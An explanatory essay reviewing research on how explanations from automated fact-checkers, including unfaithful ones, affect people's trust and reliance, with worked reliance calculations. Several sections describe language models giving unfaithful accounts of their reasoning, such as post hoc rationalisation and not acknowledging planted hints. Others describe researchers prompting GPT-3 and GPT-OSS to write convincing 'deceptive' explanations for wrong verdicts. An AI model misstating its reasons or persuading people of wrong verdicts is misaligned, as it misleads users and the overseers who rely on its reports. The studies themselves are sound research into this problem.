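# How explanations affect trust in automated fact-checkers when the explanations are unfaithful

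## Faithful explanations, convincing explanations and correct verdicts

An automated fact-checker is a computer system that takes a factual claim, such as a sentence from a speech or a social media post, and returns a verdict, usually "true" or "false". Many of these systems also give an explanation, which is a few sentences or some highlighted words presented as the reasons for the verdict. The explanation is meant to help readers decide whether to accept the verdict, because these systems make mistakes and readers would gain little from using one if they had to redo every check themselves.

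An automated fact-checker's explanation is unfaithful if the reasons it gives are not the reasons that produced the verdict. This definition doesn't imply that unfaithful explanations lead people to accept wrong verdicts, or that faithful ones would help people catch them. Both claims may be true, but many of the experiments that seem relevant test something slightly different.

### How a claim becomes a verdict

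Such a system usually starts by searching the web or a document collection for passages that bear on the claim, which serve as evidence. A model then predicts a verdict from the claim and the evidence, and the same model or another one generates the explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used this process in *Show me the evidence* to make the materials for an experiment. They took claims from professional fact-checking sites such as Snopes, paired each claim with two documents from online sources, and prompted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model with public weights, to produce a verdict and an explanation. They instructed the model to explain why it predicted the verdict by citing or summarising the evidence, and included three finished examples in the prompt. The other common format is highlighting, which shows the reader the words that contributed most to the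 output, according to some method for estimating such contributions.

A generated justification is a further piece of output, not a transcript of how the system reached its verdict. Warren and colleagues had every explanation open by naming the parts of the evidence with "the most impact" on the verdict, which amounts to a claim of faithfulness. But they produced these explanations with a prompt and some light editing by hand, without measuring impact. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a comparison of human and machine reasoning in scientific fact-checking, likewise prompts a language model for a verdict and an explanation, and repeats each request three times because the output varies between runs.

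*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to any information about that process. The explanation may therefore be a post hoc rationalisation, a text that fits the verdict but does not describe what determined it.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tests for rationalisation in fact verification using LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, which fills in blanks throughout its output over repeated passes. LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few passes and filled in the justification afterwards, which looks like rationalisation. But when the researchers fixed a wrong verdict in advance and had the model write the rest, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the correct answer in 44% of cases. The verdict also depended strongly on the quality of the justification. So even a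 model that settles on a verdict early may not simply write a justification to fit it. It isn't clear how much of this applies to most language models, which write from left to right.

### Faithful, plausible and sound

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg criticized researchers for often conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation. If the judge wrongly takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, the result may be worse than having no explanation. They also noted that a text generator trained on explanations written by people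 will produce similar ones, but this training doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct.

Fact-checking explanations also need to be sound, meaning that their statements are true and support the verdict, whether or not they played any part in producing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, instead use "sound" for reasoning that meets the standards of correct inference. They list soundness among the things to ask of a faithful explanation, but concede that it is not strictly required, because a faithful account of a model's bad reasoning will contain the bad reasoning.

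Faithful explanations, convincing explanations and correct verdicts can each occur without the others. In an invented example, the claim "The road bridge at Morrow Ferry opened in 1931" is true, and a county record among the evidence confirms it.

| Verdict | Explanation that the reader sees | What produced the verdict | Faithful? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (correct) | "The county record gives May 1931 as the opening date." | A tendency to answer "true" whenever a claim names an exact year | No | Yes |
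| True (correct) | "Claims that name an exact year are usually true." | The same tendency | Yes | No |
| False (wrong) | "A newspaper report says that the bridge opened in 1934." | That report, which is about a railway bridge nearby | Yes | No |
| False (wrong) | "Engineering surveys show that work on the deck ran into 1933." (No such surveys exist.) | Confusion with another bridge in the training data | No | No |

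The table has no column for plausibility because plausibility depends on the reader. Most people would probably find the county record and the imaginary surveys convincing. Hardly anyone would be convinced by the remark about exact years, even though it is a faithful explanation of a correct verdict, and it might well lead a reader to reject that verdict. The newspaper report is plausible only to readers who have not opened it.

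A sound explanation can also accompany a wrong verdict. If the county held a dedication ceremony in 1934, an explanation could truthfully mention it and lend some support to "false", even though cars had been crossing the bridge for three years by then.

Finding out whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the input and seeing whether the verdict changes, because reading the explanation more carefully won't show this. If the system still answered "true" when the county record gave 1941 instead of 1931, its verdict did not depend on the record. If changing 1934 to 1931 in the newspaper report turned "false" into "true", the verdict depended heavily on the report.

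*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ordinary prompts. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. They also tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, and found cases of unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt.

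Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a yes-or-no standard is unproductive, since any explanation simplifies and someone will always find an input on which it fails. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations gave real but very incomplete information about how they decide. Every model in the study produced explanations that helped other models predict its behaviour, raising prediction accuracy by between 3.8% and 10.8%. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them.

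The stated reasoning of language models is nevertheless often unfaithful. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers planted a suggested answer in the prompt, two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged it only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. They note that such tests can overstate the problem. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of cases in the models' working text but only 28.6% in the answer text. The tests used multiple-choice exam questions, so these figures don't measure how often fact-checkers' explanations are unfaithful.

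### Trust and reliance

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) follows the automation researchers Lee and See in defining trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Sharma and colleagues, for example, asked people how much they agreed with the sentence "I trust this assistant".

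Reliance is what a person does with the verdict, whether they accept it, reject it or change an earlier answer towards it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Someone on a deadline may accept verdicts from a system they consider mediocre. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes report high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them. A rise in a trust score is therefore weak evidence of how people act on verdicts and no evidence of whether they act sensibly.

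Over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls "appropriate reliance", means accepting correct verdicts and rejecting wrong ones. A simple measure is the acceptance rate for correct verdicts minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. A reader who never errs scores 100 percentage points, while one who accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores zero.

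Not every study reports enough to calculate this. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance in some form. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Eight gave the rate at which people agreed with the system, which on its own combines cases where the system was right with cases where it was wrong.

Researchers also disagree about which acceptances should count. If a reader already believes a false claim, sees the wrong verdict "true", and still believes the claim, one common scheme records this as over-reliance. Another leaves the case out because the verdict didn't change the reader's answer. To apply the second scheme, researchers must collect an answer before they show the verdict, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the task and the verdict together. They argue that people outside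 the laboratory often form no independent judgement first, and that an initial answer may anchor the final one.

### From acceptance to accuracy

In a task with two possible answers, rejecting a verdict means choosing the other answer. A person is then right in two situations: when they accept a correct verdict and when they reject a wrong one. Let p be the system's accuracy, A(correct) the rate at which people accept correct verdicts, and A(wrong) the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Then

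human accuracy = p × A(correct) + (1 − p) × (1 − A(wrong)).

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum using shares of all cases, whereas this version uses rates calculated separately for correct and wrong verdicts.

Suppose a fact-checker is right 80% of the time and shows its verdicts without explanations. Readers accept 70% of the correct verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68, and the gap between the acceptance rates is 30 points. The developers then add a fluent explanation to each verdict, and acceptance rises to 90% for correct verdicts and 80% for wrong ones. Readers' accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

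The explanations raise accuracy by 8 points, but readers now accept twice as many wrong verdicts as before, and the gap has shrunk to 10 points. Accuracy rose because readers deferred more to a system that is usually right. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an explanation can improve decisions merely by making people accept more advice, without improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. In the example, readers who accepted every verdict without reading it would reach 80% accuracy, higher than either group.

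The benefit also depends on p. The explanations raised acceptance by 20 points for correct verdicts and by 40 points for wrong ones, so they improve accuracy only if 20 × p is larger than 40 × (1 − p), which requires a system that is right more than two thirds of the time. If the system were right half the time, the same acceptance rates would give an accuracy of 65% without explanations and 55% with them. At p = 0.5, accuracy equals one half plus half the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong verdicts, so accuracy and calibrated reliance rise and fall together. Experiments that show equal numbers of correct and wrong verdicts have this convenience, but they represent a system much less accurate than anyone would want to deploy.

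The formula assumes that people who reject a verdict choose the opposite answer. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment chose between using the verdict and doing more research, and choosing more research did not commit them to the opposite answer. One can therefore compare the experiment's acceptance rates but not put them directly into the formula.

### Why a wrong verdict is not a test of faithfulness

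In a common experiment, people see claims with a model's verdicts and explanations. Some verdicts are correct and some are wrong, and researchers compare how often people accept each kind. One such experiment had crowdworkers check claims with ChatGPT's explanations. If people accept many of the wrong verdicts, and more of them than a group that saw no explanations, then the explanations caused over-reliance, but this result doesn't show that their unfaithfulness contributed to it.

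When the verdict changes from correct to wrong, the explanation usually stops being sound, because it now supports a false conclusion, and it may also become more or less convincing. A study of this design doesn't measure whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, which is a separate matter. As the bridge example showed, an explanation can be unfaithful even when the verdict is correct, or faithful when it is wrong. Young makes a related point that faulty answer keys in exam benchmarks distort the measurement of accuracy but not of faithfulness, since a model that follows a hint and then fabricates an unrelated justification is unfaithful whichever answer was right.

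If people make better decisions with explanations, it also doesn't follow that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a made-up system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do well with it because the highlighting looks better when the system is right, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached its output. It is reasonable to study usefulness on its own, as *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) does. It measures whether a reader can tell from a justification if an answer is correct, and explicitly sets aside whether the justification reflects the model's reasoning.

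Even studies that deliberately vary the explanation may not vary its faithfulness. Sharma and colleagues compared ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 with explanations they had told the models to make false. They acknowledge that they assumed the ordinary ones were faithful. In 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the AI system. If a researcher picks the verdict by hand, there is no computation for an explanation to reflect.

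A clean test of faithfulness would keep the verdict and the persuasiveness of the text fixed and vary only whether the stated reasons actually produced the verdict. But readers cannot tell two identically worded explanations apart, however the system reached its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. If faithfulness affects readers, it must do so by changing what the explanations say over many claims, and an experiment that shows each reader a few isolated verdicts may miss the effect.

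## Crowdworkers checking claims with ChatGPT's explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check claims better with ChatGPT's explanations or with passages from Wikipedia. The researchers generated the explanations in July and August 2023 with GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and published the study at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024. The results describe how people used a model that is now three years old.

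The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true and half false. (The paper gives the total as 1,500 judgements, but 20 × 16 × 5 is 1,600.) One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw one of the following:

- the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program ranked as most relevant
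- ChatGPT's verdict with its explanation
- two arguments by ChatGPT, one that the claim was true and one that it was false
- the ten paragraphs together with the verdict and explanation

Si and colleagues sampled 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia to fool other people. They chose only claims that take at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check. A typical claim, which is true, is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Most readers know little about such facts and have no stake in them, so the results may not apply to political rumours.

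The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the ten paragraphs and the claim, and asked it to say whether the claim was true according to the evidence and explain in a short paragraph. Its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without the paragraphs. The retrieval program found all the necessary sentences for 81.5% of the claims, and GPT-3.5 was right on 80.4% of those and 67.6% of the rest.

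### Similar accuracy in less than half the time

People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly. The instructions discouraged them from searching the web, so they had to rely on general knowledge and guesswork. The group with Wikipedia passages reached 73% and the group with explanations 74%. Both did significantly better than the unaided group, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

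However, people were much faster with the explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 minutes with the passages. This isn't surprising, since the ten passages averaged 188 words each, or nearly 1,900 words in total.

Explanations had opposite effects on claims that GPT-3.5 got right and claims it got wrong. The averages above combine both kinds of claim, and on those averages explanations look like the better tool because they give the same accuracy for less than half the work.

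### When the verdict was wrong

Si and colleagues divided the claims by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right. Their terms "correct" and "wrong" explanations refer only to the verdict, not the reasoning. The table gives the accuracy for each group. Its last column, calculated from the published rates, is the difference between how often people agreed with correct verdicts and with wrong ones.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong | Gap in agreement (calculated) |
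|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

With explanations, people accepted 87% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. They were therefore right on only 35% of the claims it got wrong, which is worse than chance. The 22-point gap between the two acceptance rates measures calibrated reliance for this group. For the groups that never saw GPT-3.5's verdict, the gap only measures how often their answers matched it, but it still gives an idea of how well they could have judged the verdicts. The group with passages had the largest gap.

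The explanations account for only part of the fall from 87% to 35%. The unaided group also did worse on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, which suggests that those claims were harder. It is fairer to compare the groups on the same claims. On those claims, people with explanations scored 35%, people without help 49% and people with passages 54%.

Each person saw only four or five claims with a wrong verdict, so the 35% is based on only about 70 judgements by 16 people. Si and colleagues describe the drop below the unaided group as significant, but a rough calculation from their means and standard deviations gives a t statistic of about 1.7, below the roughly 2 that a conventional two-sided test requires. The same calculation gives 2.2 for the comparison with passages. The evidence that wrong explanations are worse than no help is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are worse than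 passages.

People also wrote down how they had reached their judgements. Those who accepted wrong verdicts often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT. People spent about as long on claims with wrong verdicts as on those with correct ones, which suggests that the wrong explanations didn't generally make them stop and think.

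Extra time may not have helped anyway. Among the 16 people with explanations, those who took longer tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54). The group is too small to be conclusive, but the slower readers may have reasoned their way to rejecting verdicts that were usually right.

When people rejected a wrong verdict, the most common reason, given in 40.7% of these cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

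Readers can easily catch this kind of error just by comparing the verdict with the text beneath it, but that comparison won't reveal an explanation that is coherent and wrong. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers may catch fewer of the remaining errors, though later work on chatbots' answers finds that inconsistencies are still useful as a warning sign.

People also rejected correct verdicts. In 46.4% of these cases, they relied on personal knowledge or guessed. One person, for example, remembered a tour of Alcatraz and accepted a false claim about a music room for well-behaved inmates. In another 25%, the verdict was right but the explanation's reasoning was wrong or poor. An unsound explanation can therefore make people rely on the fact-checker too little as well as too much.

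### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues tried two ways of reducing over-reliance. In the first, they prompted GPT-3.5 once to explain why the claim was true and once to explain why it was false, then showed both explanations side by side and left readers to choose between them. They call this a contrastive explanation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for an explanation that presents two options and gives reasons for preferring one of them.

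The two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation had supported the wrong verdict, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had supported the correct one. Both changes were statistically significant. Because GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of claims, the losses outweighed the gains. Weighting the two rates accordingly gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with single explanations or passages.

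One false claim shows how the second argument could mislead readers. It stated that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 managerial wins. GPT-3.5's argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but its argument for the claim repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Readers without the passages had no good way to tell which argument was right.

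People most often decided by which argument was stronger (41.8% of responses). In another 26.9%, both arguments supported the same answer and people adopted it, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue its assigned side or undermined it. For a false claim about the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, GPT-3.5 wrote even in its argument for the claim that there was more than one. Part of the benefit of two-sided explanations therefore came from GPT-3.5 arguing poorly for wrong answers, and would disappear with a model that argued both sides equally well.

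Si and colleagues compare their method to a single-turn debate. Research on longer debates also suggests that results depend on how well the wrong side argues. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story after either a debate between two advocates or a "consultancy", in which one adviser argued for a single answer that might be wrong. With human advocates, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. With AI advocates, the figures were 78% and 80%, with no detectable difference between them. The AI debaters used less than half as many quotations from the story as the human ones. The AI consultants were also much less convincing than human consultants when they argued for a wrong answer, which left less for a second advocate to correct.

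*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) makes the same comparison for fact-checking, using 121 claims about COVID-19 and human judges with differing prior beliefs. Its results favour debate. These claims are closer than baseball records to what a fact-checker would see, and prior beliefs matter more for them.

It is also unclear how much of the effect in Si and colleagues' experiment came from the second argument. The two-sided display also left out GPT-3.5's verdict, so people could no longer adopt it without thinking. Separating the two changes would require a group that saw both arguments and the verdict.

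### Passages and explanation together

The second remedy was to show the explanation together with the Wikipedia passages, with citations linking the explanation's statements to the passages. When the verdict was right, people's accuracy was 87%, the same as with the explanation alone. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 35% for explanations alone and 54% for passages alone. None of these differences was statistically significant. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the combination saved no time compared with the passages alone.

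Of the people who correctly rejected a wrong verdict, 63.5% relied on the passages, and only 15.9% mentioned a contradiction in the explanation. Yet on claims with wrong verdicts, the group that had both passages and explanations did no better than the group that had only the passages, and possibly worse. Seeing a wrong answer may have influenced how people read the evidence, but the numbers are too small to tell.

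Seeing the evidence didn't always help, because people sometimes misread it. When this group rejected a correct verdict, 38.1% had misinterpreted the evidence and 28.6% didn't have enough of it. One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT's explanation listed nine tours and concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim. One reader found only a couple of tours in the passages and nothing about eleven, but still judged the claim true.

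Si and colleagues conclude that combining passages and explanations may be redundant, which seems a bit too strong. Weighting the rates as before gives the combination about 77% overall, the highest of the five groups. An experiment with 16 people per group can also easily miss a real improvement of a few points. Later studies have returned to showing evidence beside explanations.

### How accurate the system has to be

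Two calculations put these results in perspective. Neither appears in the paper.

The first compares the readers with someone who accepts every verdict. That person would have scored 78%, while people who read the explanations scored 74%. The exact margin is uncertain, because the acceptance rates in the table imply that readers would score 76% if the verdicts they saw were as accurate as the system's verdicts overall. Each person saw a random selection of claims, and the explanation group may have seen slightly more wrong verdicts than average. If GPT-3.5 was right on only 75% of the claims they saw, accepting every verdict would have scored just one point higher than they did.

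Blind acceptance is still not a good policy, because users rarely know how accurate a system is on the claims in front of them, and someone who accepts everything will never catch a mistake.

The second calculation asks how accurate the system must be before its explanations are more useful than passages. Let p again be the share of verdicts that are correct. Using the rates in the table,

accuracy with explanations = 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

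accuracy with passages = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p).

Compared with passages, explanations raise people's accuracy by 8 points when the verdict is right and lower it by 19 points when it is wrong. They raise accuracy overall only if p, the share of verdicts that are right, is above about 70%, the point at which 0.08p equals 0.19(1 − p). If the system were right 60% of the time, people would score 66% with explanations and 69% with passages. If it were right 95% of the time, they would score 84% and 78%.

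GPT-3.5 was only a little above the break-even point, which is why the overall scores were so close. The 70% break-even point is a rough estimate because the 8-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points. Changing the gain by one standard error would put the break-even point as low as 59% or as high as 86%.

The calculation also assumes that acceptance rates stay the same as the system improves. A current model would probably get more of these Wikipedia claims right than GPT-3.5 did, which favours explanations. But its remaining mistakes might be more convincing, in which case people would accept more than 65% of them. The usefulness of its explanations depends on both changes, which this experiment didn't measure.

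Someone checking 100 claims would also save about two and a half hours by reading explanations instead of passages. The time saved might justify a few extra mistakes when sorting through trivia, but not when deciding whether to publish an accusation.

### No measure of faithfulness

Si and colleagues varied whether the verdict was right but never measured whether the explanations were faithful. The closest they came was comparing GPT-3.5 with and without the Wikipedia passages. The passages raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 78%, so they must have changed at least 37 of the 200 verdicts. But this doesn't show that the sentences mentioned in an explanation decided the verdict, since the researchers didn't alter those sentences to see whether the verdict changed.

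The explanation about Charles Evans Hughes was probably unfaithful. The facts it gave supported "true", so something else must have led GPT-3.5 to answer "false". It may have misread the claim, which used the phrases "shuffled off this mortal coil" and "submerged in soil". The participant who caught the mistake only needed to see that the explanation was not sound, without knowing whether it was faithful or what had led GPT-3.5 to its answer.

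In the two-sided condition, at least one of the arguments cannot be GPT-3.5's reason for its verdict. If GPT-3.5 judged a claim true, its argument that the claim is false was not the reason. GPT-3.5 was told to argue each side, so quite possibly neither argument was the real reason. Yet on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people made fewer mistakes when they saw both arguments than when they saw a single explanation. It is therefore possible to reduce over-reliance without making explanations more faithful.

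### The same comparison with a newer model

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, ran a similar comparison with GPT-OSS:20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Their 162 participants checked answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found, rather than published claims. About 70% of the answers were correct. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by GPT-OSS.

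Explanations were again the fastest aid, at 25 seconds per answer compared with 33 for the paragraphs and 46 for the full article. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 81% with explanations, 83% with the paragraphs and 86% with the full article. But people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 64.7% for those with paragraphs and 71.5% for those with the full article.

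The accuracy and acceptance figures can be combined to estimate how often people accepted correct and wrong answers. With explanations, they accepted about 98% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With paragraphs, they accepted about 84% and 19%. At these rates, explanations beat paragraphs only if the system is right more than about 74% of the time, which is close to the break-even point for GPT-3.5. The agreement may be partly luck, since the tasks were so different, but the basic pattern is clearly not limited to the older model. The evidence here also comes from a larger sample, with 54 people in each group.

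The effect was strongest for answers that summarised or combined information from several parts of an article. For simple answers, such as a location, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy.

Irons and colleagues also measured trust on a seven-point scale. People given explanations rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4, compared with 4.3 for people given paragraphs and 4.1 for people given the full article. The three groups trusted the supporting information itself about equally, so the explanations seem to have increased trust in the answers without being trusted more than the original text. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted more answers and then concluded that the system must be accurate.

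The researchers asked GPT-OSS for plausible but incorrect answers, and then instructed it to justify every answer, whether right or wrong. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants took the justifications for independent checks. GPT-OSS sometimes produced an objection to a wrong answer despite the instruction, and the researchers left those objections in. This experiment is closer to a test of unfaithful explanations than the one with GPT-3.5, but no group saw explanations from a model that had actually been asked to check the answers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the over-reliance came from the misleading description.

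### A shift towards "true"

*On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied crowd workers who rate the truthfulness of statements. Some websites and researchers use them because professional fact-checkers can't keep up with the volume of misinformation. The workers judged statements under several conditions, with and without a language model's verdicts and explanations.

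Wrong labels misled the workers, much as wrong verdicts did in the experiment with GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues also found that workers who saw information from the model tended to overestimate how truthful the statements were. Simply deferring to the model would produce this pattern only if the labels themselves overestimated the statements' truthfulness overall. This error is especially unwelcome in fact-checking, whose main purpose is to identify false statements.

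More encouragingly, workers reported lower confidence when they made mistakes because they had relied on the model, so at some level they may have noticed that something was wrong. A fact-checking service could ask its workers how confident they are and send the doubtful cases to someone else. How well this would work depends on how large the difference in confidence is, and the results with GPT-3.5 suggest some caution. When Si and colleagues converted people's confidence to a scale from 0 to 1, people with any kind of help averaged more than 0.6 even on wrong judgements. The two groups that saw only ChatGPT's text were less confident than those with passages, but they were also less confident when their judgements were correct.

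Xu and colleagues also found that workers behaved differently from one another once they could see the model's output, and suggest that relying on it is a strategy in its own right. If so, an average acceptance rate may describe few individual workers. A 65% acceptance rate for wrong verdicts could come from a group in which everyone is somewhat too trusting, or from one in which about two thirds accept every verdict and the rest check carefully. Better explanations might help the first group but would do little for workers who never read them.

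## News headlines with explanations written for the wrong verdict

Si and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so some of the over-reliance in their experiment may have come from the verdict alone. Readers who know nothing about a claim may adopt whatever answer they get. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict by showing some participants only a verdict on each news headline and showing others an explanation as well. The researchers chose the verdicts and made about half of them wrong.

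### Making GPT-3 argue for either verdict

GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline and twelve sample explanations from articles on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, then had it complete "This is FALSE because..." or "This is TRUE because...". For each of 40 headlines, GPT-3 wrote five explanations for the correct verdict and five for the wrong one. Danry and colleagues call these "honest" and "deceptive" explanations based only on which verdict they put in the prompt; GPT-3's task was the same in both cases.

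Participants never saw most of these texts. The researchers ranked them by how close they were in meaning to the headline and how few words they repeated, and kept the highest-ranked. After instruction from a professional fact-checker, they checked the facts and dropped explanations whose truth or falsity didn't fit the intended role. They then removed some at random to balance the set. This left 28 headlines, 17 true and 11 false, each with one explanation per verdict. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity.

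People did the fact-checking for Danry and colleagues' filter, so their argument that it is automatic and therefore free of selection bias is only partly right. They wanted to test deceptive explanations "at their best", and a fact-checker that publishes its model's explanations unfiltered would probably show weaker ones.

Even after filtering, the explanations varied in quality. One true headline reported that rats had besieged a Chipotle restaurant in New York, eating avocados and attacking staff. GPT-3's explanation for "false" read like the work of a real fact-checker. It traced the story to a British tabloid that cited unnamed managers, and added that no reliable outlet had reported it. A false headline claimed that the Biden administration was begging Donald Trump for nuclear command codes. GPT-3's explanation for "true" was that Biden was hiding from his record and running out of places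 to hide.

The explanations for correct verdicts were not much better. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), lists all the texts. The researchers classified 14 of the 28 honest explanations as not logically supporting their verdicts, the same number as for the deceptive ones. In one, the reason given for rejecting the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize was that Barack Obama won it in 2009. The verdict is correct and Obama did win that year, but that doesn't rule out Fauci winning in another year.

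### 589 participants and 11,780 ratings

The participants were 589 US citizens recruited through Prolific. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw the AI's feedback and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly assigned 289 people to see verdicts alone and 300 to see verdicts with explanations. The slider for the second rating started at the person's first answer, so ignoring the feedback took no effort, which may have kept the effects small.

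The published paper gives three different numbers of observations. The abstract gives 11,780, which is 589 people times 20 headlines. The methods section gives 23,840 in one place and 23,980 in another. These larger numbers seem to be left over from the 2024 preprint, which reports 1,192 participants because it includes a second experiment with trivia statements. The results for headlines are the same in both versions.

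### How much the verdict does by itself

Danry and colleagues report that a wrong verdict without an explanation changed belief by +0.71 for false headlines and −1.72 for true ones. They report the further effect of the explanation as +0.32 and −0.72. Of these four numbers, only +0.71 is a movement on the five-point scale.

The numbers are coefficients from a regression with interaction terms, so some are differences between effects. The −1.72 is the difference between a wrong verdict's effect on true headlines and its effect on false ones. The effect is 0.71 on false headlines, so it is 0.71 − 1.72, or −1.01, on true ones. The 0.32 is the difference between what an explanation adds to a wrong verdict and what it adds to a correct one. Adding up the coefficients gives the average final rating for each group, which is easier to understand.

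| What people saw | True headlines | False headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline only (estimated) | 3.25 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Correct verdict | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Correct verdict and explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict and explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

The top row shows estimates of people's first ratings, which are the explanation group's final ratings minus the average change. The estimates are nearly the same for honest and deceptive explanations, which suggests that they are about right.

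People began with a modest ability to tell true headlines from false ones, rating the true ones 1.25 points higher. A wrong verdict of "true" or "false" nearly eliminated this difference, even without an explanation. Adding an explanation moved belief another quarter of a point in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline, and people ended up believing the false headlines more than the true ones. About two thirds of the total shift came from the verdict and the rest from the explanation.

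The explanations also made correct verdicts slightly more effective, by 0.15 points for true headlines and 0.07 for false ones. On average, an explanation moves belief about 0.11 points towards the truth when the verdict is correct and 0.25 points away from it when the verdict is wrong. The explanations would therefore improve beliefs overall only if the system were right more than about 69% of the time. Si and colleagues' data gave a similar break-even point, but this is probably a coincidence, because that calculation compared explanations with Wikipedia passages rather than with bare verdicts. The gains here are also so small that their exact size is very uncertain.

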